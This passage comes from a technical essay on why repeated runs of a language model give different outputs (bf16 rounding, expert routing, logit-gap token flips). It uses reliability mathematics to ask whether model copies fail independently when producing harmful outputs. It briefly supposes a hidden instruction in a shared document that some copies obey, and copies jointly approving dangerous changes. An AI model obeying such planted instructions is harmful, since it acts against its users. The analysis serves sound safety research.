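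This noise was larger than its level suggests, though Li calls it very small. The level gives the typical noise in each number as a fraction of the length of the token's whole vector. For a vector of 1,000 numbers, noise at 0.005 adds up to about 16% of the vector's length. By comparison, rounding a number to bf16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. The experiment shows that routers are sensitive to moderate noise, but not how often rounding changes their choices.

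Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, and the developers adjust its weights according to how well the answers score. They usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the adjustments with another. Both programs run the same weights on the same text but round numbers differently.

Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a server program, and then ran the same text through the model in Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two copies on the same server software would probably differ less, because SGLang and Megatron differ in more than batch size. But the results show that numerical differences between two correct programs can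 change many routing decisions.

The mismatch can make training collapse because the developers adjust experts that did not produce the answer. Ma and colleagues' remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the server program used and has the training program use the same ones. Others have adopted replay, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixtures of experts for keeping reinforcement learning stable. ZAYA1-8B sends each token to a single expert, so switching experts replaces the expert's entire contribution.

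In models that use several experts per token, swapping one expert changes the layer's output less, because the expert most likely to be swapped out is the one that was only just selected, and it normally has the smallest weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts per token, so the smallest weight can't exceed one eighth.

Xin's experiments are consistent with this. Xin trained very small models several times, changing only how the work was divided among processors, and thus the order of addition. In the first few steps, the routing decisions that changed were almost all near-ties. By a stricter definition than a gap of 0.1, 2.7% of decisions were near-ties with 8 experts per layer, and 23.3% were with 64. By the end of training, changing the division of work had changed 68% of the decisions with 8 experts and practically all of them with 64. Yet the models' predictions differed by about the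 same amount in both cases. Xin suggests that small experts are largely interchangeable. In training, however, an early difference changes the weights, which causes further differences. This can't happen between copies whose weights are fixed.

### How much of the variation routing explains

Dense models also vary, even though they have no router. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared the tokens a small dense model ranked most likely when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Processing the texts alone again changed none of them.

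Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared dense models with mixtures of experts more directly, by running one prompt in batches of different sizes and counting the distinct answers. In an initial test, the dense Qwen3-8B gave two answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four, but this contrast disappeared when Verma repeated the test five times:

| Model | Type | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
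| Qwen3-8B | dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

The mixtures of experts varied more than the dense models, except for one that tied with a dense model. The models also differ in size and training, and Verma did not record which experts the mixtures used. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that routing adds variation, and they don't show how much it adds.

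Replay allows a better estimate because it removes the differences in expert choice but leaves the other rounding differences. Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.00154 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Replay reduced the Qwen3-30B-A3B figure to 0.00075. So expert choice accounted for about half of that model's mismatch, and for nearly nine tenths of the amount by which it exceeded the dense model's. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports a smaller reduction of about 38% on the same model, using a different measure.

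Routing has a larger effect on rare, big discrepancies. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs were about ten times as common in the mixture of experts as in the dense model. Replay removed most of that difference. So swapped experts can probably change the chosen token at some steps where the logit gap is too wide for ordinary rounding to change it.

The share of changed tokens due to routing also depends on the size of the numerical errors. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* studied the errors from storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Changes in routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changed tokens with 4-bit weights, but for 48% to 66% with 8-bit weights, which cause smaller errors. The numerical differences between batches are usually smaller still, so routing may also account for a large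 share of the tokens they change, though the paper did not test this.

On servers that don't drop tokens, routing adds variation only when rounding has already produced a difference. *The Unseen Variable* summarizes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large mixture-of-experts model, and got 80 distinct ones. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. Those kernels don't stop tokens from competing for places in an expert, so competition can't have caused the variation in this test, and the router at most amplified differences that began as rounding.

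## How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. Rounding may change the last digits of every logit, but the text stays the same as long as the same token has the highest one at each step.

### The logit gap and the token flip

The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits at one step. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits z_1 and z_2 on one server, and that rounding on a second server shifts them by e_1 and e_2. The second server ranks the runner-up above the original favorite if

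e_2 − e_1 > z_1 − z_2

The left-hand side is the perturbation, or how far rounding moves the two logits relative to each other, and the right-hand side is the gap. A token flip is a change in the chosen token caused only by such a numerical difference.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* by rearranging the definitions. Leaving exact ties aside, the chosen token changes if and only if the error raises at least one other token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. An error that raises all logits equally therefore has no effect on the choice. If no logit moves by more than ε, the gap between any two can change by at most 2ε, so the choice cannot change when the top two logits are more than 2ε apart.

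In the customer-support example, the logit gap between looking up the order and escalating the case was 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, so rounding would have to change the gap by more than 1.15 to change the choice. Yuan and colleagues report a real case in which a much smaller change was enough. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model wrote "have". At a temperature of 1, the logit gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the gap in the first run was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. Neighboring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, the smallest possible change in one of them could close the gap.

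At most steps, the two most likely tokens are far from tied. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) reports a median logit gap of 3.12 between them over 18,689 steps of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. A gap that size makes the top token about 23 times as likely as the runner-up, and ordinary rounding will not change the choice on any server.

### Where flips occur

The range of gaps at risk of a flip can be narrow. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports that the small dense model changed its top token at 62 of 32,640 steps in a batch of 32. All 62 flips were among the 1,405 steps with a gap below 0.05. Only about one in 23 of these near-ties flipped, because the perturbation must exceed the gap and also push in the right direction. The largest perturbation in this test was 0.086.

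That test used fp16. The researchers then compared three number formats on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, again with 32,640 steps each:

| Format | Smallest nonzero perturbation | Typical perturbation (standard deviation) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000121 | 0 |
| fp16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| bf16 | 0.0625 | 0.0837 | 320 |

The smallest nonzero perturbation is 8 (2³) times as large in bf16 as in fp16, and 8,192 (2¹³) times as large in fp16 as in fp32, because the formats store 7, 10 and 23 fraction bits respectively. The typical perturbation, however, was only about 870 times as large in fp16 as in fp32, because fp32 is fine enough to represent errors that build up over many of its small steps. In the two 16-bit formats, about half of all perturbations were exactly zero, because the underlying error was smaller than one step of the format and rounded to zero.

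*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* derives a rule for the errors that compression causes, which should hold for other small random errors too:

flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ(0) · E|Δg|

Here ρ(0) is the density of steps with a gap close to zero, and E|Δg| is the average size of the perturbation. The rule includes a factor of one half because half of the perturbations widen the gap. It fits the counts in the table. From fp16 to bf16, perturbations grew eightfold and flips about sevenfold. In fp32, perturbations were about 870 times smaller than in fp16, so the rule predicts about 0.05 flips for the whole test, and there were none.

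The perturbations stayed about the same size as batches grew, with their typical size varying by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, presumably because the library added the numbers in the same order for all three.

At some sequence lengths, the perturbations disappeared. In bf16, batching changed the gap at about 54% of steps for texts of 256 tokens. For texts of 512 tokens, it changed the gap at no steps, whether the batch size was 8, 16 or 32. For texts of 320 or 384 tokens, it changed the gap at no steps in a batch of 32, but at about 54% of steps in the smaller batches. This invariance is accidental and may not hold on another GPU or library version. An engineer who tested only texts of 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't vary.

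Rounding differences are larger in bf16, so they can change which token is chosen even when the gap between the top two scores is wider. Khan and R ran Qwen3-0.6B in bf16 on 150 prompts, first generating one token at a time and then in three other ways that should give the same text. Within 128 tokens, putting four prompts in a batch changed 69% of the answers, and padding the prompts to a standard length changed 68%. The third method was speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens with little compute and the model checks them all in one pass. Checking four guesses per pass changed 60% of the answers.

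The three methods produced 296 first differences, all at steps with a gap of 0.375 or less. The two leading logits were exactly tied in 39% of these cases, but in only 1.5% of all steps. A greedy decoder's fixed rule breaks exact ties the same way every time, but logits that are tied on one server may not be tied on another.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared bf16 with fp16 instead of comparing batches. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gave different outputs on 59 of 100 math problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the gap was exactly zero at the step where the outputs separated. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap at the comparison steps was about 5.9. The rounding error inside the model was about the same in both groups, so the gap mattered more than the size of the error.

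### How often larger models flip

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured flip rates in five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's output in batches of various sizes with a batch-invariant reference, and counted steps only up to the first difference, because the input texts differ after that. Across two sets of math problems and one of programming tasks, the flip rate ranged from 0.32% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math to 1.27% for Qwen2.5-7B on programming.

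In the four ordinary chat models, the two tokens involved in a flip were always among the three highest-scoring candidates, and were usually the top two. In the fifth model, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, the reference run's token was outside the batched run's top 50 in about 10% of flips. Near-ties do not explain these cases, because a small perturbation can't easily change a token's rank that much.

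The size of the perturbations also varied between models. Among the 50 highest logits, Chu and colleagues found a maximum shift of 0.52 in the smallest Llama model and 4.21 in Qwen2.5-7B. A limit such as 0.05 or 0.375 therefore applies only to one model in one number format. The general pattern is still strong enough that some serving systems recompute only the steps with a small gap.

Training can change the number of near-ties. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* describes an experiment in which a half-billion-parameter model practiced grade-school math problems with an extra term in its training objective:

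loss = ordinary loss + λ · max(0, m − g)

Here g is the logit gap, m is the desired minimum gap and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Steps with a gap above m incur no penalty. The researchers set m to 1.5, twice the 99.9th percentile of perturbation size. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, which itself tends to widen gaps by making the model more confident. The share of answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of flips fell from 197 to 128.

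The penalty also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1% and did not help on programming tasks. The remaining flips still had a median gap of 0.125, and with a weaker penalty, one flip occurred at a gap of 0.875. The training made near-ties rarer but could not change the hardware's rounding.

### How small risks add up

Divergence is the point from which two runs on the same prompt produce different text. It begins with the first flip, and a long answer offers many chances for one. If every step has the same independent probability r of a flip, the chance of at least one flip in n steps is

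1 − (1 − r)^n

If two runs diverge at a rate of 0.3% per token, the chance that they have diverged is 26% after 100 tokens and 95% after 1,000. At 1.3%, the chance is 73% after 100 tokens and nearly 100% after 1,000. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of Yuan and colleagues' results, reasoning models, which write long answers, diverge on practically every problem in bf16.

The formula works well for short answers of one kind. The fine-tuning experiment had the 197 flips across 256 answers of about 119 tokens each, an average of 0.77 per answer. At random, about 54% of the answers would contain at least one flip, and almost exactly that share diverged. With the extra penalty, the average was 0.5 flips per answer, for which the formula gives 39%, and 38.1% diverged.

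It works less well across different kinds of prompts, because some texts contain many more near-ties than others. In Khan and R's experiment with speculative decoding, 41% of answers to math problems changed, compared with 81% of answers to a set of easy multiple-choice questions. Gaps of 0.25 or less occurred at 5.6% of steps in the math answers and 10.2% of steps in the multiple-choice answers.

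Averaging the flip rate across prompts makes divergence look more likely than it is. Suppose half of all prompts have a flip rate of 0.1% and the other half 0.5%. The average is 0.3%, for which the formula gives a 95% chance of divergence in 1,000 steps. But the chances for the two halves are 63% and 99%, so about 81% of answers diverge overall.

The steps are also not independent, because rounding is not random. Two copies that process the same prompt under exactly the same conditions throughout make the same rounding errors and never diverge, however long the answer is. When Khan and R repeated their reference run, none of 60 answers changed. Verma found that switching between two attention kernels changed the text of 55% of answers to math problems, whereas rerunning the same kernel changed less than 1%. The chance of divergence depends on how often conditions differ between the two servers,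 as well as on the length of the text.

Rounding errors also last beyond the step that causes them, because the server stores the affected keys and values in the KV cache and reads them again at every later step. Khan and R measured the effects of errors from the current step and errors already in the cache separately over 5,253 steps. Current errors alone changed the top token at 40 steps, cached errors alone at 42, and both together at 37, so the two effects did not simply add up. A copy that spent its first hundred tokens in an unusual batch can therefore choose a different token from another copy later, even if their current batches are the same.

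A single trial is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer will change. In Verma's initial test of Qwen3-8B, the answer changed at token 58 in a batch of eight identical prompts but not in batches of 32 or 128. It did not change in any of the five repeats.

### What happens after the first flip

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next. After a flip, one run continues from text containing "know" and the other from text containing "have", so the two would go on differing even if all later arithmetic were exact.

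Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly this happens. They ran 350 prompts from real conversations through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same prompts at six per second so that they shared batches. Every answer was 512 tokens long. For the 80 prompts they show in detail, the two answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. After the first difference, though, most pairs had almost no matching tokens before the second.

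Because this comparison goes position by position, it can make the texts look more different than they read. If one run uses a phrase that is one token longer, everything after it shifts by one position, so even a later paragraph with the same wording no longer lines up. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, 24 of the 59 pairs of differing outputs had different lengths. In one pair the difference was 236 tokens, although outputs were capped at 256.

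Measurements by Chu and colleagues point to a more sudden change than the one Yuan and colleagues describe, in which numerical errors accumulate as the model writes until the texts separate. Chu and colleagues compared the keys and values of a batched run with those of the reference. Before the first flip, the difference stayed at about the same low level. At the flip, it jumped about 41-fold for the keys and 44-fold for the values in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

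Chu and colleagues then corrected each flipped token, along with its keys and values, and let the run continue. In the four models they tested this way, the whole text matched the reference after an average of 0.93 to 2.35 corrections per answer. So the long stretches of different text must have come mainly from a few changed tokens, because growing numerical errors would have caused new flips after each correction.

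A program that makes only one decision has no later steps in which a rounding difference could grow, although a change in that decision can still be a serious error. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, which assign a text to a category such as positive or negative. Changing only the shape of the batch changed no labels in fp32. In bf16 it changed some, and these changes were concentrated where the two leading categories were nearly tied.

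### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In a test, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. The answers first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

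With greedy decoding, each answer used whichever token had the higher logit on the server at that moment. The two logits were probably almost equal, and rounding left "Queens" ahead in 99.2% of cases. A different pattern of traffic could have split the answers 600 to 400, so the observed split does not mean that the model gave "Queens" 124 times the probability of the other token.

The most common of the 80 distinct texts appeared 78 times. These figures limit how often two answers chosen at random are identical. If text i makes up a share p_i of the answers, the chance of a match is the sum of the squared shares:

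P(match) = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_80²

This sum is smallest when all 80 texts are equally common, which gives 1/80, or 1.25%. It can't exceed the biggest share, 7.8%, because each p_i² is at most 0.078 · p_i and the shares add up to one. So two random answers are identical between 1.25% and 7.8% of the time.

A constant divergence rate of 0.25% to 0.44% per step would produce the same result over 1,000 steps. That is close to the lower end of the range Chu and colleagues measured, although this model is a mixture of experts with many times more parameters than theirs.

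The chance that two random answers agree at the first fork is much higher:

0.992² + 0.008² ≈ 0.984

Most of the variety arose after token 103. The eight answers with "New York City" can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the 992 with "Queens" must have split into at least 72. If only the choice at token 103 had mattered, two copies would have agreed 98.4% of the time, even though their full texts differed in more than nine cases out of ten.

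## What it means for copies to fail independently

Safety depends more on how well one copy's harmful output predicts another's on the same prompt than on how many distinct texts the copies produce.

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s, when they were trying to make critical programs, such as those that control aircraft, more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and all the versions run at once and take a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models what happens when some inputs are harder than others for every team. The same mathematics fits copies of a language model, with each copy treated as a version.

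### From harm probability to correlation

The harm probability p(x) is the chance that a copy given input x produces a harmful output. At temperature zero, the randomness in the output comes from rounding and server load. At higher temperatures, it comes mostly from the random draw of tokens. The overall rate of harm, m, is the average of p(x) over the inputs that copies receive in use.

Suppose that two copies receive the same input and are independent once that input is fixed. For a given x, in other words, knowing what one copy did gives no further clue to what the other will do. Both then do harm with probability p(x)². The average of this over all inputs is E[p²], whereas two copies that were independent overall would both do harm with probability m². The difference is the variance of p:

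E[p²] − m² = Var(p)

Dividing by m(1 − m), the variance of one copy's yes-or-no result, gives the correlation between copies:

correlation = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

Eckhardt and Lee use coins to show that two events can be independent under each condition but correlated overall. Two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and one condition is chosen at random for both, with equal probability. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. If one coin lands tails, the 60% condition is slightly more likely, and so is tails on the other coin. The correlation is the 0.01 difference divided by each coin's variance of 0.25, or 0.04.

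The correlation is 0 only if p(x) is the same for practically every input, and 1 only if practically every p(x) is either 0 or 1. So a low rate of harm doesn't make copies independent. If a model always does harm on one prompt in a million and never on the others, the correlation between its copies is 1.

A second form of the equation is easier to use in a test. Two copies disagree when exactly one of them does harm, which happens with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). If d is the average of this over all inputs, then d = 2(m − E[p²]), and substituting gives

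correlation = 1 − d / (2m(1 − m))

The denominator is the rate at which fully independent copies would disagree. An evaluator can estimate the correlation by running every prompt twice and counting harmful outputs and disagreements, without estimating p(x) for each prompt.

### A thousand prompts and ten copies

Suppose a model always refuses 950 out of 1,000 prompts and always answers 48 of them harmfully. On the other 2, refusing and complying are nearly tied, and each copy has an even chance of doing harm. Then:

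m = (48 + 2 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.049

d = (2 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.001

correlation = 1 − 0.001 / (2 × 0.049 × 0.951) ≈ 0.989

When n copies get the same prompt, the chance that all of them do harm is E[pⁿ], and the chance that at least one does is 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ]. With ten copies, the two borderline prompts add 0.002 × 0.5¹⁰ to the first probability and 0.002 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) to the second. The table compares the result with full independence and with a noise-free machine, on which one borderline prompt happens to always lead to harm and the other to a refusal.

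| Ten copies, one random prompt | All ten do harm | At least one does harm |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Noise on 2 of the 1,000 prompts | 4.8002% | 4.9998% |
| Full independence, same m | about 1 in 13 trillion | 39.5% |

Noise lowers the chance of a joint failure by a tenth of a percentage point and raises the chance of at least one failure by the same amount. It changes nothing on the 998 settled prompts, where even a million copies would all do harm on the same 48.

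Whether variation between copies helps or hurts depends on how many copies it takes to cause harm. If a single copy can leak a customer database, variation makes a leak more likely. If ten copies must all approve a dangerous change, variation makes approval less likely. Noise can also change m, the overall rate of harm. If a noise-free machine would have refused both borderline prompts, noise raises m from 4.8% to 4.9%.

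A majority vote lies between these cases. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting lowers the failure rate on inputs where p(x) is below one half, raises it where p(x) is above one half, and doesn't change it at one half. With three copies, a 10% chance of harm falls to 2.8%, and a 90% chance rises to 97.2%. In the example with 1,000 prompts, every p(x) is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the majority of any odd number of copies does harm as often as a single copy, 4.9% of the time.

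Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all of this, and the example supports them. A disagreement rate of 0.001 could come from 2 prompts in 1,000 that each have a 50% chance of producing harm, or from about 5.6 in 1,000 that each have a 10% chance, and voting would help only in the second case.

### Versions of a program

Even a small correlation can make a calculation that assumes independence badly wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of the versions that programmers might write to fail. By the formula above, the correlation is only about 0.03. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a vote among 5 versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, reaching that failure rate takes 17 versions.

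John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence in 1986 with 27 human programmers, whose programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three.

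Those agents used 23 models and three programming languages, a variety that copies of one model lack. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions written by different methods. If methods A and B have failure probabilities p_A(x) and p_B(x), the chance that both fail is

E[p_A p_B] = m_A m_B + Cov(p_A, p_B)

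The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and then the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Copies of one model that receive the same input share a single function p(x), so the covariance becomes the variance of p(x), which can't be negative. If the copies' failures are independent once the input is fixed, they therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent across all inputs.

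### Gray's two kinds of bug

Identical copies have nevertheless protected computers from software faults for decades. Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which built machines for banks and other customers who needed to avoid outages. Tandem's systems paired a running process with a backup that took over if the first one stopped. Both ran the same program, with the same bugs, so an input that crashed the first might be expected to crash the backup too.

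*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) attributes most bugs left in well-tested software to rare circumstances, such as two operations happening in an unlucky order or a device failing for a moment. When the backup retries the operation, the circumstances have changed and the bug usually does not recur. Gray called these bugs Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them. Bohrbugs, named after Bohr's solid model of the atom, recur on every retry, and ordinary testing finds most of them before the software goes into use.

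Gray checked the error logs of several dozen systems for faults in the spooler, a program in which a second process retries an operation after the first fails. Only one of the 132 software faults also stopped the second process. Gray guessed that several thousand bugs remained in Tandem's 4 million lines of code, yet software caused only about a quarter of the outages in the main analysis.

The protection depended on the backup running under slightly different conditions. Some designs instead run both processes in lockstep, executing the same instructions at the same moment on separate processors. This protects against broken hardware, but a programming bug stops both processes in the same way. Similarly, two copies of a language model make the same rounding errors when they process the same prompt in identically shaped batches on identical hardware.

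Later evidence from other software was less favorable. *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?* (Chandra and Chen, 2000) examined faults in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, and found that 72% to 87% did not depend on the operating environment. A backup running the same program would hit those faults again. The difference from Gray's result may be partly because the later study used bug reports, and programmers more readily report bugs they can reproduce.

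A harmful disposition in a language model has features of both Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs. It sits in the weights, which every copy shares, so a prompt that triggers it strongly will trigger it on every retry, as with a Bohrbug. On a borderline prompt, the outcome depends on the traffic at that moment, as with a Heisenbug. Gray's point about testing also applies, because developers can find and train away a harmful response that occurs every time, provided they try a prompt that triggers it. The harmful responses that remain after testing would be those that appear only sometimes and those with triggers that nobody tried. Accidental variation could protect against the first sort, but not against an untested trigger that works every time.

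Tandem's processes also checked their own inputs and results and stopped when they found an error, which signaled the backup to take over. AI companies often lack this advantage, because a copy of a model that writes a harmful answer usually keeps running. A second copy that would have refused helps only if something compares the two answers or detects the harm.

### Shared errors within one model

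Several recent studies measured how often samples from one model share mistakes. The mistakes were wrong answers, not harmful actions, and the models sampled tokens at random instead of decoding greedily. Random sampling usually varies a model's output much more than rounding does, so the mistakes of greedy copies would probably be even more strongly correlated.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether answers to questions were correct, ten times per answer at temperature 0.7. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. They calculated it separately for correct and incorrect answers, so it reflects shared errors and not just the difference between the two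 groups.

If N judgments have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More judgments would hardly help, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the example with 1,000 prompts, where ρ is 0.989, ten copies are worth about 1.01 independent ones.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of task, making rough numerical estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question correlated at 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%.

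Their data also support the assumption behind the formulas. After they subtracted a model's average error on each question in each run, the remaining errors of two copies were nearly uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.010 and 0.032. The copies' errors were therefore independent on a given question, but strongly correlated across questions because the copies tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 or 1.0 spread the answers out but left them centered on the wrong value, so the error of a team's combined answer changed by about 1% at most.

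*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the reliability gained by voting among programs with the gain expected if their failures were independent. The programs were solutions to 224 programming problems, generated by twelve models at temperature 0.6. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the expected gain, and voting among five achieved 24%. Mixing models raised the figure to 44%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs. A safety engineer would most want a second copy to behave differently in such rare and extreme situations.

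Using different models does not make errors fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes.

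Reasoning may have a similar effect within one model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times per problem, with their reasoning mode on and off and the weights unchanged. On a set of 500 math problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning increased the match rate in all ten combinations of model and test set. But it also made errors rarer, reducing the average share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time from 37% to 14%. The match rate measures whether two wrong answers are the same, not whether both copies are wrong, so it can't replace the correlation defined above. But it suggests that when copies of a model both fail, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they use reasoning.

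*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 random samples at temperature 0.5. Such an error looks like the extreme case, a settled prompt with p(x) equal to 1. But an answer with a probability of 82% would also appear in all 15 samples in about one of every 20 tests. If that answer were harmful, ten copies would all give it only 14% of the time, compared with 100% for a settled prompt. A test with 15 samples therefore can't establish that every copy will fail.

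### Five premises

The argument that accidental variation protects against many copies doing the same harmful thing needs five premises:

1. Without noise, copies given the same input act alike.
2. Noise changes their outputs.
3. The changes reach the harmful decision, such as whether to refuse or comply.
4. The changes are independent between copies.
5. The noise will still be there when it matters.

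Without premise 4, rounding could push all ten copies the same way on each borderline prompt in the 1,000-prompt example. The chance that they all do harm would then stay at 4.9%, the same as with no noise. Premise 5 could fail if providers remove the variation, or if the copies that could do the most damage run on a system without it.

The second premise is well supported for text, since batching alone changed most of the answers in some tests. The first premise is true of greedy decoding almost by definition, but it matters only if copies receive the same input and decode greedily.

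### Whether deployed copies are alike to begin with

Most copies in use receive different inputs. One reads a contract for a lawyer while another helps a student with an essay, and even two users who type the same question may have different earlier messages. An agent's context also fills with the results of its own searches and commands.

Differences in context can make copies behave differently even without noise. Suppose a hidden instruction in a widely circulated document works in 30% of the contexts in which copies read it, and that greedy decoding on an ideal machine always gives the same result in the same context. The probability that ten copies in unrelated contexts would all obey is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The probability that at least one would obey is 97%. The correlation formula still applies if x stands for the shared document alone and p(x) is averaged over the contexts.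 A rounding difference that matters on 2 prompts in 1,000 adds very little by comparison.

Copies with different contexts can still fail together, because those contexts often have large parts in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists shared system prompts, agent software and sources of retrieved documents among the things that can make AI systems fail together. A flaw in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, reaches every copy that uses that prompt.

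Ghanem also applies Eckhardt and Lee's model to copies with different jobs, such as one that writes code and one that reviews it. Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks, the writer makes a serious mistake half the time and the reviewer misses it 80% of the time. Neither fails on easy tasks. An undetected mistake then occurs on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%, of tasks. This is ten times the 0.4% obtained by multiplying the copies' average failure rates, 5% and 8%, because both copies fail on the same tasks despite having different prompts.

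Communication can also make copies more alike. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read one another's estimates and revise their own over three rounds, the spread within a team shrank by 93%. The copies' shared error hardly changed, and they gained little accuracy.

Many copies also don't decode greedily. Some models reject or ignore a temperature setting, and others accept one but come with advice against lowering it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0, because a lower value may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning.

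Sampling can change the outcome on far more prompts than rounding can. Take a prompt on which one token decides between refusing and complying, and suppose the refusal token's logit is higher by 3.12, the median gap in Khan and R's small model. Ordinary rounding can't close a gap that large, so greedy copies all refuse. At a temperature of 1, if these are the only two candidates, each copy complies with a probability of about 4%, and two copies disagree about 8% of the time. Rounding might change the 4% slightly, but nearly all of the disagreement comes from the random draw. Copies that use the same seed can lose much of this variety because they can draw the same random numbers.

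So accidental variation is the main difference between copies only when they decode greedily on identical prompts. For example, a company may run one document through a fixed template several times and take a vote, or have several copies of a grader mark the same answer. Premise 1 holds in these cases, and the company may believe it has several opinions when it has little more than one.

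## Whether the numerical differences are independent from copy to copy

The correlation formula assumes that, for a given input, one copy's result doesn't help predict another's. But rounding follows fixed rules, so two copies running under the same conditions make exactly the same errors. Whether the changes are independent between copies, as premise 4 states, therefore depends on how often copies run under the same conditions.

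### A small number of arithmetic paths

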